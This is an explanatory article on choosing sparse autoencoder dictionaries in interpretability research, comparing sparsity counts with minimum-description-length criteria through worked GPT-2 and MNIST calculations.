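# Simplicity criteria for choosing sparse autoencoder explanations

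## What a sparse autoencoder explains and how its simplicity can be measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute and how. When a language model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Each activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. An SAE rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions in that space, drawn from a large learned dictionary. If each direction corresponds to something recognisable, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence, the sum works as an explanation of the activation.

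Many dictionaries reconstruct the same activations about equally well but do not all give the same explanation. Researchers therefore choose among them by simplicity, usually by counting the directions each explanation uses. A rival proposal is to count the bits each explanation takes. The two measures often agree, but they can disagree about how finely to divide a concept and how large a dictionary to train. It is also not obvious that either measure singles out one explanation.

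### Encoder, decoder and training loss

Individual neurons, the entries of an activation, make poor explanations by themselves. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and a neuron that mixes unrelated features is polysemantic. One suspected cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction spread across many neurons. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

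It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a value $f_i$ for each of its hidden units, the latents. It does so by weighting and adding up the entries of $x$, adding a constant, and replacing any negative result with zero, so that most latents end up at exactly zero on any given input. The decoder then adds up one direction $d_i$ per latent, scaled by the latent's value, plus a fixed offset $b$:

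$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_D d_D$$

The set of directions is called the dictionary, and its width, $D$, is the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on about 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

Take a toy layer with three neurons, no offset, and the activation (2, 3, 4). Suppose the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), each of length one. Then

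$$(2, 3, 4) = 2 \times (1, 0, 0) + 5 \times (0, 0.6, 0.8)$$

and the explanation consists of two active latents with values 2 and 5. The count of active latents, averaged over inputs, is L0; here it is 2. The sum of their sizes is L1; here it is 7.

Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over the dataset. The first is the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The second is a penalty for using latents, normally $\lambda$ times L1, where the constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. The penalty uses L1 mainly because L0 is hard to train on. L0 jumps by 1 when a latent switches on and is flat everywhere else, so it provides no useful gradient for training, while L1 changes smoothly with the size of an active latent.

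Replacing L0 with an L1 penalty can distort the latents' activations. In the toy example, lowering the second latent from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the squared error and takes $0.5\lambda$ off the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, this reduces the total loss by 0.25, so the trained SAE will understate the latent even though L0 has not changed.

### Why error and human judgement do not settle the choice

People can judge how interpretable a latent is. Bricken and colleagues asked an annotator to score latents and neurons, without knowing which was which, on a 14-point scale for how confident, specific and consistent an interpretation they allowed. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could form no hypothesis about it, while the median latent scored 12. But the annotator rated only 412 ranges of activation strength across 162 latents and neurons, a tiny sample of one dictionary, and the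 team called the approach "labor intensive".

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, point out that ratings are not only slow but also not differentiable, whether they come from people or from a language model used in their place. Ratings arrive after training and give the optimiser no gradient to follow. Automated ratings can also mislead. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model and trained an SAE on the result, its latents had a higher median automated score than those from the real model, apparently because so many of them each fired on a single token and were very easy to describe.

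Reconstruction error is quick to compute and easy to train on, but it cannot be used to choose how wide a dictionary should be. An extra latent can always stay inactive, so adding one never raises the lowest error a dictionary can reach, and in practice lowers it. In Bricken and colleagues' experiments, reconstructions from 4,096 latents preserved 79% of what the layer contributes to the language model's predictions, while those from 131,072 latents, trained with the same sparsity penalty, preserved 94.5%.

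A sparse autoencoder can score perfectly on both reconstruction and L0 and still be only a lookup table. This happens when the dictionary has one latent for each distinct activation in the dataset, so a single active latent reconstructs each input perfectly. Ayonrinde and colleagues start their argument from this problem, because someone who minimises L0 always has a reason to widen the dictionary until L0 reaches 1.

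### Feature splitting

Wider dictionaries divide concepts more finely. In the 512-latent dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three, and the 16,384-latent one had many more. They called this feature splitting, in which several specific latents in a wide dictionary cover what one latent covers in a narrow dictionary. Some of these splits are informative. Of the three base64 latents, one fires mostly on letters, another on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction nobody had looked for.

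Later writers argue over the example of the letter "P". In a narrow dictionary, a single latent fires on the token "P" at the start of words such as "Pattern". In wider dictionaries, it splits into what Bricken and colleagues call a "zoo" of P latents, each for different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues say there are dozens and cite the case as undesirable splitting, which wastes dictionary capacity without adding explanatory power.

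Bricken and colleagues had interpreted it in nearly the opposite way. The single coarse latent seemed like a bug to them, because a model can learn what tends to follow a given token without using any of this layer. The finer P latents had different effects on the neurons and on the model's output, so they thought the network had many P features all along and the narrow dictionary had merged them.

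The forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* gives a general way to tell good splitting from bad. Splitting is desirable when it adds a new direction for a natural concept that the dictionary had represented badly, for example when separate latents for quantifiers and category theory replace a single latent for mathematical terminology. It is undesirable when the new latent only combines directions already in the dictionary, which lowers L0 but improves nothing else.

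The toy layer shows the undesirable kind. If we add a third latent whose direction is (2, 3, 4) scaled to length one, roughly (0.37, 0.56, 0.74), the activation (2, 3, 4) needs only that latent, at a value of about 5.39. L0 drops from 2 to 1 and L1 from 7 to 5.39, while the reconstruction remains exact. A reader of the new explanation learns nothing more about the activation and can no longer see that it was made of two parts.

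On real data, it is harder to tell whether a split adds a distinction. One of the wider dictionaries had over a hundred latents for the word "the", including "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics. Bricken and colleagues considered that the L1 penalty might have created these latents, and that the network might actually represent "the" and "physics" separately and add them. But they thought the split was probably partly real. A network that only adds the two can raise the probability of words that follow "the" and of words common in physics, whereas a dedicated direction lets it predict more precisely which nouns follow "the" in a physics text. Whether a split adds a distinction therefore depends partly on how the network later uses the latent, which a count of active latents does not measure.

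### Five measures and three kinds of simplicity

The choice of measure therefore matters, and there are at least five candidates. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) offers a vocabulary for sorting them. To help researchers choose between two competing explanations of a network, it lists explanatory virtues, which it defines as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The list draws on Bayesian accounts of explanation, the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Carl Hempel, and the physicist David Deutsch. It includes accuracy, which is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data, and simplicity, which the paper divides into three kinds.

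*Parsimony* is the number of entities that the explanation posits. *Conciseness* is its description length, the number of bits needed to transmit it. *Complexity*, in Kolmogorov's sense, is the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Lower values are better for all three measures.

| Criterion | Quantity | Kind of simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Average number of active latents per input | Parsimony |
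| L1 | Sum of the sizes of the active latents | None strictly; a trainable stand-in for L0 |
| Width | Number of latents in the dictionary | Parsimony |
| Description length | Bits needed to transmit the latents and the decoder | Conciseness |
| Program length | Length of the shortest program that outputs the explanation | Complexity |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi place sparsity under parsimony and description length under conciseness. The other rows follow from their definitions. L1 fits badly because it depends on a scaling convention. Halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every direction halves L1 but leaves the explanation unchanged. Bricken and colleagues hold every direction at length one, which prevents this rescaling.

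L0 and width both count entities, but reaching the same error with fewer active latents generally takes a wider dictionary. An instruction to posit as few entities as possible is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies whether the entities are the latents active on one input or all the latents in the dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that parsimony is hard to define for this sort of reason, and add that it counts an intricate object and a trivial one as one entity each. The merged latent in the toy example illustrates this. They accordingly rank parsimony in their rubric as a weak form of simplicity, below the other two.

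L0 has the clearest ideal form of the five. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) puts the number of non-zero latents directly into the training loss. It shows that, as the weight on this term shrinks towards zero, the problem approaches finding the encoder and decoder that reconstruct every activation exactly with the fewest non-zero latents on average. The paper calls this model infeasible and uses it as a point of reference. Program length is even less practical, because no procedure computes the shortest program in general and the answer shifts by a constant with the programming language. It can serve as an ideal, but it can't be used to rank two dictionaries.

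That leaves description length as the serious alternative to L0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that replacing sparsity with description length solved three problems for SAEs by avoiding undesired splitting, giving a principled choice of width, and making the explanation unique. "Solved" looks too strong, because the works they cite in support are Ayonrinde's own, and elsewhere in the same paper they call the right measure of simplicity for interpretability an open question.

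There is a better argument for conciseness elsewhere in their framework. From Deutsch they take the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can tweak it without making it worse, and they formalise it as a local maximum of

$$\log(\text{accuracy}) - \text{complexity}$$

where the complexity measure is left open. If one measures complexity in bits, and takes the logarithm to base 2, the maximum of this quantity is the minimum of another: the bits needed to state the explanation plus the bits needed to state the data once the explanation is known. The explanation earns its length by shortening the account of the data, and an added part that shortens nothing counts against it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that ordinary SAE explanations fail here, because researchers widen dictionaries or allow more active latents without a clear justification, and because some latents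 have so little effect on the network's output that they are free parameters.

### Entropy and the two-part code

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which predates SAEs, is to choose the model that describes the data completely in the fewest bits, including the bits needed for the model's parameters. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) applies it to dictionaries for signals such as images, and uses it to choose the size of the dictionary, among other things. An earlier paper, *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle* (2010), divides the description of one sample into bits for the residual (whatever the sum of directions leaves over), for which directions are active, for their signs, and for their values.

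Ayonrinde and colleagues brought the principle to SAEs by treating one as a communication scheme. Suppose the sender wants to pass an activation to a friend who will tolerate a small error. The sender transmits the values of the latents, $z$, and also the decoder that turns those values back into an activation. This is a two-part code, and its length is the sum of the parts:

$$DL = |z|_{\text{bits}} + |\text{Dec}|_{\text{bits}}$$

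Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this to sending a program as source code along with the compiler needed to run it. You send the compiler only once, however many programs follow. Similarly, the first term grows with the number of activations but the second, for the decoder, does not, so they leave the decoder out of the calculation for large datasets.

Leaving out the decoder is safe when its bits are spread over enough activations. A decoder with 4,096 directions of 512 numbers each, at 8 bits a number, takes about 17 million bits. Spread over 8 billion activations, this is a negligible 0.002 bits per activation. Spread over 60,000, it is about 280 bits per activation, which could easily outweigh differences in the bits needed to encode the latents. Leaving out the decoder also means that a dictionary's width affects the measured description length only through the latents.

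The cost of the latents is a matter of entropy. If a variable takes the value $v$ with probability $p(v)$, and sender and receiver both know these probabilities, the shortest average message per outcome is

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v) \log_2 p(v)$$

bits. A fair coin costs 1 bit per toss. A latent that fires on 1% of tokens costs far less, because "off" is nearly always the right guess: about 0.08 bits to convey whether it fired. A hundred independent latents of that sort cost about 8 bits per token in total, against 100 bits for a plain list of yeses and noes. This is how an SAE can compress an activation while using many more latents than there are neurons.

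Latents also have sizes, and specifying a real number to unlimited precision would take infinitely many bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore round the values as coarsely as they can while keeping the error acceptable, then compute each latent's entropy from a histogram of the rounded values. If the rare latent above takes one of 32 equally likely values whenever it fires, its size adds 5 bits on 1% of tokens, or 0.05 bits per token on average, which brings its total to roughly 0.13 bits.

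With the length defined, the criterion follows. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$,

$$MDL_\varepsilon(x) = \min DL(\text{SAE}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Loss}(x, \hat{x}) < \varepsilon$$

and an SAE that attains the minimum is $\varepsilon$-MDL-optimal. The loss may be the reconstruction error or the damage to the language model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. As a selection procedure this means training many SAEs of different widths and sparsities, keeping those within tolerance, and taking the one with the shortest description. Ayonrinde and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, and they list the expense of so many training runs as a limitation.

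Unlike the older work, the definition has no term for the residual. It ignores any error below $\varepsilon$ and rules out any SAE whose error is larger. The researcher has to choose $\varepsilon$, and the answer can depend on that choice. A reader of the forum version asked whether one SAE might win at a coarse tolerance and another at a fine one. The team replied that it expected this for SAEs of fixed precision but had not tested it rigorously.

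The measure is also used for purposes other than choosing a width. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses it to compare ordinary SAEs with models whose latents are grouped into blocks. Comparing the number of latents with the number of blocks is not very informative, because a latent in an ordinary SAE has one dimension and a block has several.

### Independent additivity

A short message is not necessarily readable. A nonlinear decoder might compress activations further than any SAE, but the meaning of one latent would then depend on the values of the others, so a reader would have to consider them in combination. This is infeasible even for pairs, since a dictionary of 4,096 latents has more than 8 million pairs.

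For this reason Ayonrinde and colleagues impose a second requirement, independent additivity. A person must be able to understand each latent alone, and the explanation of a sum of latents must be the sum of their explanations:

$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

Summing explanations in words roughly means concatenating them, so "big", "blue" and "ball" make "big blue ball", while summing activations means adding vectors. An ordinary SAE automatically meets the condition for vectors because its decoder only adds them. Some other designs also meet it, including trees in which a more specific latent can fire only when its parent does.

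The requirement also fixes how to count. If the reader takes in each latent without reference to the others, the message has to encode each one without reference to the others, and the total length is the sum of the separate lengths:

$$DL(z) = \sum_i H(p_i)$$

Information theory alone would not give this formula, which adds up the entropy of each latent separately. Two latents that always fire together on the same 1% of tokens take 0.16 bits per token to encode separately but 0.08 to encode jointly, because the second adds no information. The sum of separate entropies is never less than the joint entropy, and equals it only when the latents are statistically independent. The difference is the extra length needed to keep each latent readable on its own. Correlated latents therefore tend to lengthen the description, which gives the criterion a basis for choosing between splitting and merging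 latents that L0 lacks.

In a simplified version of the letter "P" example, the formula gives 0.081 bits for the on-or-off state of one latent that fires on 1% of tokens. Suppose ten context-specific latents replace it, each firing on 0.1% of tokens and never two at once. L0 is unchanged, because exactly one of the ten fires wherever the old latent did, but the description grows to 0.114 bits. If the ten directions are almost identical, the extra 0.033 bits bring no benefit. If they differ enough to reduce the error noticeably, a dictionary without them would need more bits elsewhere to stay within tolerance, so the split may shorten the description overall.

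The proposal is attractive because it measures how much each distinction adds to the description length. Whether shorter descriptions are also easier for people to interpret is an empirical question, and the earliest evidence was discouraging. Before settling on manual inspection and a few rough indicators, Bricken and colleagues looked for a metric of this kind, under which the best dictionary would minimise the total information in the autoencoder and the data. This total did not generally correlate with sparsity or with how interpretable the latents seemed to them. Dictionaries with hundreds of active latents per input and low error could score better than sparser ones with higher error. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare only SAEs that meet the same error tolerance, which limits how far low error can make up for an explanation with many active latents, but the shortest description may still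 not be the most interpretable.

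## Counting the bits in one GPT-2 activation

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate their measure with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In the smallest version, an activation is a list of 768 numbers. They compare three ways to send one: as the latents of an ordinary SAE, as the 768 numbers themselves, or as the name of an entry in a dictionary that contains every possible activation. A hand calculation shows that one of the three published figures is wrong.

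### Three ways to send it

The entropy formula needs the distribution of every latent. For a quick comparison, Ayonrinde and colleagues replace it with a rough upper bound that needs only three numbers:

$$DL \lesssim L_0 \, (B + \log_2 D)$$

Here the sender lists the active latents. Picking one latent out of $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and stating its value takes $B$ bits, where $B$ is the precision of the values.

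The SAE is one of twelve that Bloom (2024) published in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2 Small*. At layer 8 it has about 25,000 latents, of which about 65 are active on a typical token. Naming a latent therefore takes 14.6 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow 7 bits for its value, which is an 8-bit number without the sign, since an SAE's latents are never negative. That makes 21.6 bits per active latent and 1,405 bits per token. (Bloom's unrounded figures, 65.47 active latents and a width of 24,576, would give 1,413.)

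Sending the raw activation doesn't require identifying each number, because all 768 are sent in a fixed order. At 7 bits each, they take 5,376 bits. This slightly understates the total because the entries can be negative. Adding a sign bit to each would bring it to 6,144 bits.

The giant dictionary is the extreme form of the lookup table, with one entry for every possible passage, because an activation depends on the current token and everything before it. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE was built for passages of 128 tokens, so the dictionary needs $50{,}257^{128}$ entries, or about $10^{602}$. Only one entry is active at a time, and Ayonrinde and colleagues give the description length as 13,993 bits.

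L0 ignores dictionary width, so ranking by L0 alone strongly favors the giant dictionary, which has 1 active latent, compared with 65 for the SAE and 768 for the raw numbers.

The bound increases only slightly with dictionary width. Doubling the SAE's dictionary adds one bit to the index of each active latent, or 65 bits in total. The wider dictionary offsets this increase if it reaches the same error with 62 active latents instead of 65.

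### The third figure

A reader, Seonglae Cho, commented on the forum version of the paper that he could reproduce the first two figures but not the third. He calculated $128 \times \log_2 50{,}257$ as 1,998.98 bits and asked where he had gone wrong.

He hadn't. One of the team replied that they had also multiplied the 1,999 bits by 7, for the bits in the value. But the bound adds $B$ to the length of the name. Multiplying would make sense only if the sender had to repeat the name for every bit of the value. With $L_0 = 1$ the bound gives

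$$1 \times (7 + 128 \times \log_2 50{,}257) \approx 2{,}006 \text{ bits}$$

The reply partly conceded the point, saying that one might not want to treat the single entry as having a value. In that case Cho's 1,999 would be correct, though still more than the SAE's 1,405. The reply also called the calculation "mostly an illustrative example." Both the forum version and the paper give the figure as 13,993.

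| What the sender transmits | L0 | Width | Published bits | Bits from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents of the SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Raw activation | 768 | – | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One entry per possible passage | 1 | about $10^{602}$ | 13,993 | 2,006 |

The SAE still has the shortest description, so the intended conclusion holds that the best explanation is sparse, but not as sparse as possible. However, the two extremes switch places. The giant dictionary is by far the worst option in the published figures, but in the corrected figures its description is much shorter than the raw activation's and only about 40% longer than the SAE's. That is surprisingly short for a dictionary with more entries than there are atoms in the universe, which suggests that the calculation leaves something out.

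### Unequal errors

The SAE is also the only one of the three options that loses more than rounding error. Its reconstruction accounts for 93% of the variance in the activations, and Bloom reports that replacing the layer-8 activations with their reconstructions raises GPT-2's prediction loss from 3.3 to 3.45. The 93% figure holds only for short passages. A commenter who tested the neighbouring layer-7 SAE on longer text measured 82% to 86%, and participants in the discussion traced most of the gap to passages longer than 128 tokens.

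Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison "slightly unfair" for this reason. It is more than slightly unfair to the raw activation, because a sender who may lose 7% of the variance has no need to spend 7 bits on every number. *Structuring Sparsity*, whose code also charges for the residual, uses a standard formula for this kind of trade. If a normally distributed number has variance $\sigma^2$ and the receiver tolerates a mean squared error of $\delta$, the number costs about

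$$\tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta}$$

bits. With $\delta$ at 7% of the variance, this is 1.92 bits per number, or 1,473 bits for all 768.

Practical codes only approach that figure, but it assumes the worst case, in which the 768 numbers are independent and vary equally. Any correlation would allow a shorter message. So at equal error, the SAE's advantage over the raw activation shrinks from nearly fourfold to about 5% under the bound, and might disappear. The SAE stays clearly ahead only if its own code is also made more efficient.

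### Cheaper names for the same latents

Codes more efficient than the bound are easy to find, because listing 65 latents one after another also conveys their order, which the receiver doesn't need. There are $65!$ possible orders, so specifying one wastes about 302 bits.

The sender can instead number all the possible sets of 65 latents and transmit the number of the right set:

$$\log_2 \binom{25{,}000}{65} \approx 647 \text{ bits}$$

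Naming the latents individually took 950 bits. With the same 455 bits for the values, the total falls from 1,405 to about 1,102 bits. The number of active latents varies from token to token, so the receiver also has to know how many to expect. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* sends that count first, which would add at most 15 bits here.

This code still treats every latent as equally likely to fire. The entropy formula uses their actual firing rates instead, which saves bits because the rates are uneven. If all 25,000 latents fired at the same rate, about once in 385 tokens, their separate on-or-off entropies would sum to 652 bits, almost the same as before.

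In practice, latents fire at uneven rates. Bloom describes a well-trained SAE as one in which most latents fire on fewer than one token in 1,000. If the layer-8 SAE is like this, a minority of latents that fire much more often must account for most of the 65 active on a typical token. If, for example, 1,000 latents each fire on 4% of tokens and the other 24,000 share the remaining 25 activations per token, the on-or-off entropies add up to about 526 bits and the total falls to 981. The total would fall further if some values were more common than others, because each value needs the full 7 bits only when all 128 possible values are equally likely.

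The explanation's description length is 1,405, 1,102 or 981 bits depending on the code, even though the same latents fire with the same values and produce the same reconstruction. A description length therefore means little unless we know the code, and a comparison between two SAEs is fair only if both use the same one. L0 does not have this problem because it is 65 under any code.

### Paying for the dictionary

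All of these totals leave out the second part of the two-part code, the decoder. At 7 bits per number, the SAE's dictionary takes

$$25{,}000 \times 768 \times 7 \approx 134 \text{ million bits}$$

The dictionary adds 134 bits per token when spread over a million tokens, 0.45 over the 300 million tokens on which Bloom trained the SAE, and 0.13 over a billion. Under the simple bound, the SAE's total, including the dictionary, drops below the raw activations' 5,376 bits per token after about 34,000 tokens.

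A finer precision for the dictionary does not change this much. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* uses roughly $\tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 n$ bits for each number in the dictionary, where $n$ is the number of samples, because more data justify more precise directions. For 300 million tokens that is 14 bits instead of 7, which doubles the dictionary's contribution to 0.9 bits per token. This contribution shrinks as the number of tokens grows, because the bits per number increase only logarithmically.

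If the bits needed to describe the dictionary aren't counted, a dictionary that memorises the dataset scores far better than the SAE. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe their extreme case as a dictionary with a row for each activation in the dataset, but they set its width to the number of possible passages. A dataset of 300 million tokens contains at most 300 million activations. Picking one of those takes 28 bits, and its value takes 7, so the bound gives 35 bits per token, one fortieth of the SAE's 1,405.

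The SAE doesn't reliably beat the full-sized dictionary either. Naming one of the dictionary's entries amounts to sending the text of the passage, at 15.6 bits for each of the 128 tokens. If the sender goes through a passage in order, the receiver already has the earlier tokens, so each new activation requires only one more token. That takes fewer bits than naming a single SAE latent and giving its value. But the dictionary is worthless as an explanation, since it only repeats GPT-2's input.

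Memorising fails once the dictionary's own bits are included in the total. Each row stores a complete activation, which takes 5,376 bits, and the sender uses it only once. More data doesn't lower the bits per token, because every new activation needs a new row. Adding the 35 bits that point to the row gives 5,411 bits per token, which is more than sending the raw activation with no dictionary. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* treats using fewer bits than the raw data as a basic sanity check for any such code, and the memorising dictionary fails it. The dictionary of all possible passages does far worse, because no dataset could be large enough to offset the bits needed for $10^{602}$ rows.

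A single expression covers all these cases. If the dataset has $N$ tokens, the dictionary costs

$$5{,}376 \times \frac{D}{N}$$

bits per token. For Bloom's SAE there are 12,000 tokens per latent, and the cost is negligible. For the memorising dictionary $D = N$, and the cost is as large as the activation. So it is the dictionary term that rules out memorising. Dropping it is safe when the width stays fixed as the data grow (strictly, it is enough for the width to grow more slowly than the data), and unsafe when each new batch of data can bring new latents.

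The term also penalises rare latents. Each latent's direction takes 5,376 bits to describe. The SAE's latents fire an average of about 780,000 times each in 300 million tokens, which works out to less than a hundredth of a bit per use. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 is used only 3,000 times, so its direction adds 1.8 bits per use. That is still small beside the 21.6 bits for its name and value, but it grows in inverse proportion to how often the latent fires.

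Researchers still leave the dictionary out of the count. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, assume that sender and receiver have agreed on the SAE in advance, so its parameters are "shared infrastructure and do not count toward the rate". They measure the rate by L0. This works for their question, which concerns SAEs whose width is limited from the start.

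Choosing a width is a different task because the number of bits needed to describe the dictionary varies with width. Expanding the GPT-2 dictionary from 25,000 latents to a million would raise that number from 0.45 to 18 bits per token, spread over the same 300 million tokens. Under the simple bound, one active latent takes more than 18 bits, so leaving out the dictionary's bits would rarely change which width is chosen. With a thousandth of the data, the dictionary would take about 18,000 bits per token, enough to determine the choice on its own.

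## Choosing a dictionary width on synthetic data and handwritten digits

Dictionary learning requires the researcher to choose the dictionary's width, the number of directions to look for, in advance. With too few, the dictionary misses some features, and with too many, it splits single features into parts. In a short note in *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Anthropic's interpretability team tried to choose the width by counting information, months before it published its dictionaries for a language model. The team wondered whether one definition could settle both what a feature is and how many there are, and proposed that features are "the simplest factorization of the activations".

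### The bounce in synthetic data

A factorization here means writing the matrix of activations as a product, $A = SD$, where $S$ holds the values of the latents and $D$ holds the directions. The "total information" is the amount needed to represent both matrices. The team sorted the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins and counted more information for entries in rarer bins. Unlike the later measure for SAEs, this total includes the dictionary, $D$.

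To test the idea, they made data with known factors by randomly projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions. They then ran a standard dictionary-learning algorithm with many dictionary sizes and L1 penalties, and plotted each solution's error against its total information. The curve "bounced" where the dictionary size matched the true number of factors. Solutions of that size matched the true directions best and formed the frontier of the plot, where reducing the error requires more information.

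A made-up example shows why this should happen. Suppose the data have 100 true factors, 5 of which are active in each of 10,000 samples. Each active value takes 5 bits, and each number in the dictionary takes 6.64 bits, the maximum for 100 bins, which applies when all the bins are equally likely. Suppose also that a dictionary of 50 directions needs 20 of them per sample to reach the same error as a dictionary of 100, and that a dictionary of 200 splits every factor in two.

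| Width | Active | Bits for on or off | Bits for values | Bits for dictionary | Total per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 48.5 | 100 | 1.1 | 149.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 28.6 | 25 | 2.1 | 55.8 |
| 200 | 5 | 33.7 | 25 | 4.3 | 63.0 |

L0 does not distinguish the last two dictionaries, but total information does. The penalty is also much larger for a dictionary that is too narrow than for one that is too wide.

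Anthropic asked readers to treat the note like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting, and added that bounces in real data would be significant evidence for "real features". That October, Bricken and colleagues reported that the measure failed on a real language model, where dense dictionaries with low error could score better than sparser ones. One possible reason is that once a dictionary for synthetic data holds all the true directions, a sixth active latent barely reduces the error. In real activations, the error may keep falling as many more latents become active.

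### Five steps

The procedure of Ayonrinde and colleagues holds the error fixed instead. It adapts a classical method for choosing between statistical models and has five steps:

1. Choose a tolerance for the error, either in the reconstruction or in the language model's predictions. For a small dataset, measure the reconstruction error on held-out data.
2. Train a set of SAEs that meet the tolerance.
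3. Find the coarsest rounding of the latents' values that stays within the tolerance.
4. Add up the entropies of the rounded latents.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest sum.

The second step takes a lot of compute because width and L0 can both vary. At each width, only the sparsest SAE that still meets the tolerance is likely to be chosen, and finding it may take several training runs. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest learning the sparsity setting during training, which would remove some of these runs.

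### Fragments, strokes and whole digits

They tried the procedure on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The SAEs encode the images themselves, so each latent's direction can be viewed as a picture. The team used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the largest latent values across a batch of inputs and set the rest to zero. Researchers can therefore set the average L0 directly, without an L1 penalty, and a complicated image can still use more latents than a plain one.

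Training typically took more than 1,000 passes through the data and continued until the error on held-out images settled or the SAE began to overfit. The tolerance was a mean squared error of 0.0150. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical pixel is off by about 0.12. Roughly 5 bits per active value were enough, because rounding to that precision changed the error by about 0.0001, no more than the error varied between the trained SAEs.

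Among SAEs with the same error, the description length was shortest at an intermediate L0, where the latents looked like pen strokes, long segments of line that could belong to several digits. With narrower dictionaries and a higher L0, the latents became small fragments of digits and eventually dense patterns spread over the whole image, like those from principal component analysis. The description length grew in proportion to L0 in this range, which suggests that the values of the active latents accounted for most of it. With wider dictionaries and a lower L0, the latents began to resemble whole digits from the dataset. Few were active at a time, but identifying them in such a large dictionary took many bits.

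The simple bound from the GPT-2 calculation shows roughly where the minimum lies. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents and an image needs 10 of them. Each active latent takes about 15 bits, 5 for its value and 10 for its name, so the image takes about 150. A wider dictionary that needs only 9 active latents gives a shorter description if it has fewer than about 3,200 latents. Above that width, the longer names add more bits than removing one latent saves. So the description stops getting shorter when removing one active latent in ten would require more than three times as many latents in the dictionary.

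### What the digits can show

The result fits the intuition that a digit is made of strokes, but several things weaken it as evidence for the criterion.

A minimum is not surprising, because when one term falls with width and another rises, their sum will often be lowest at some width in between. In the synthetic experiment, the team could compare that width with the number of factors it had put into the data. Handwritten digits have no known number of factors, and the team's only check was whether the latents looked sensible.

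Ayonrinde and colleagues made that judgment by eye, from a random sample of latents that ranged from frequently to rarely active. They report no ratings and no test of whether the strokes help anyone predict or change what a network does. Strokes may not be easier to interpret, since a latent that looks like a slanted 7 is at least as easy to name as one that looks like a diagonal line. The better argument for strokes is that they can be reused. A reader who has learned a few hundred strokes can understand a digit that nobody has drawn before, without having to find the nearest match among thousands of whole digits.

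Held-out data are also more important than the brief mention in the first step might suggest. As with GPT-2, a dictionary that memorises the data seems to need very few bits if the bits for the dictionary itself aren't counted. With one latent for each of the 60,000 MNIST training images, it would need only 21 bits to describe each image. This dictionary fails on held-out images because a new handwritten 7 rarely matches an old one closely enough to meet the tolerance.

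The bits needed to describe the dictionary are a more serious problem here than they were for GPT-2. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so at 5 bits a number each latent's direction takes 3,920 bits, or about 0.065 bits per image when spread over 60,000 images. Widening the dictionary from 1,000 latents to 3,200 therefore adds 144 bits per image, almost as much as the entire description in the example. The true figure would be lower, since pixels near the border are nearly always blank and take few bits. Still, counting the dictionary's bits would favour narrower dictionaries than the published procedure does, and might move the minimum from strokes towards fragments.

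The number of dead latents (those that never fire) may indicate when a dictionary is wide enough. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2024 that this number starts to rise beyond a certain width, and Ayonrinde and colleagues noticed that the description length on MNIST began to increase at about the same width. Dead latents have zero entropy, so they can't directly cause the increase in description length. Perhaps both increases begin when the SAE has no more useful directions to learn. If this pattern held in general, researchers could save computation by counting dead latents instead of computing entropies, but Ayonrinde and colleagues did not test it systematically and warn that it may depend on the dataset.

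### Changing the tolerance

These results all used a single tolerance, and a different one could change the winner. If the tolerance exceeds the variance of the images, the best SAE has no active latents, because the fixed offset already supplies an average image. At a slightly stricter tolerance, one blurred template per image might be enough, and whole digits would win. Strokes can win only when the tolerance is too strict for those templates. In a footnote to the forum version of the paper, the team concedes that whether the criterion excludes near-copies of the data depends on the tolerance and the dataset.

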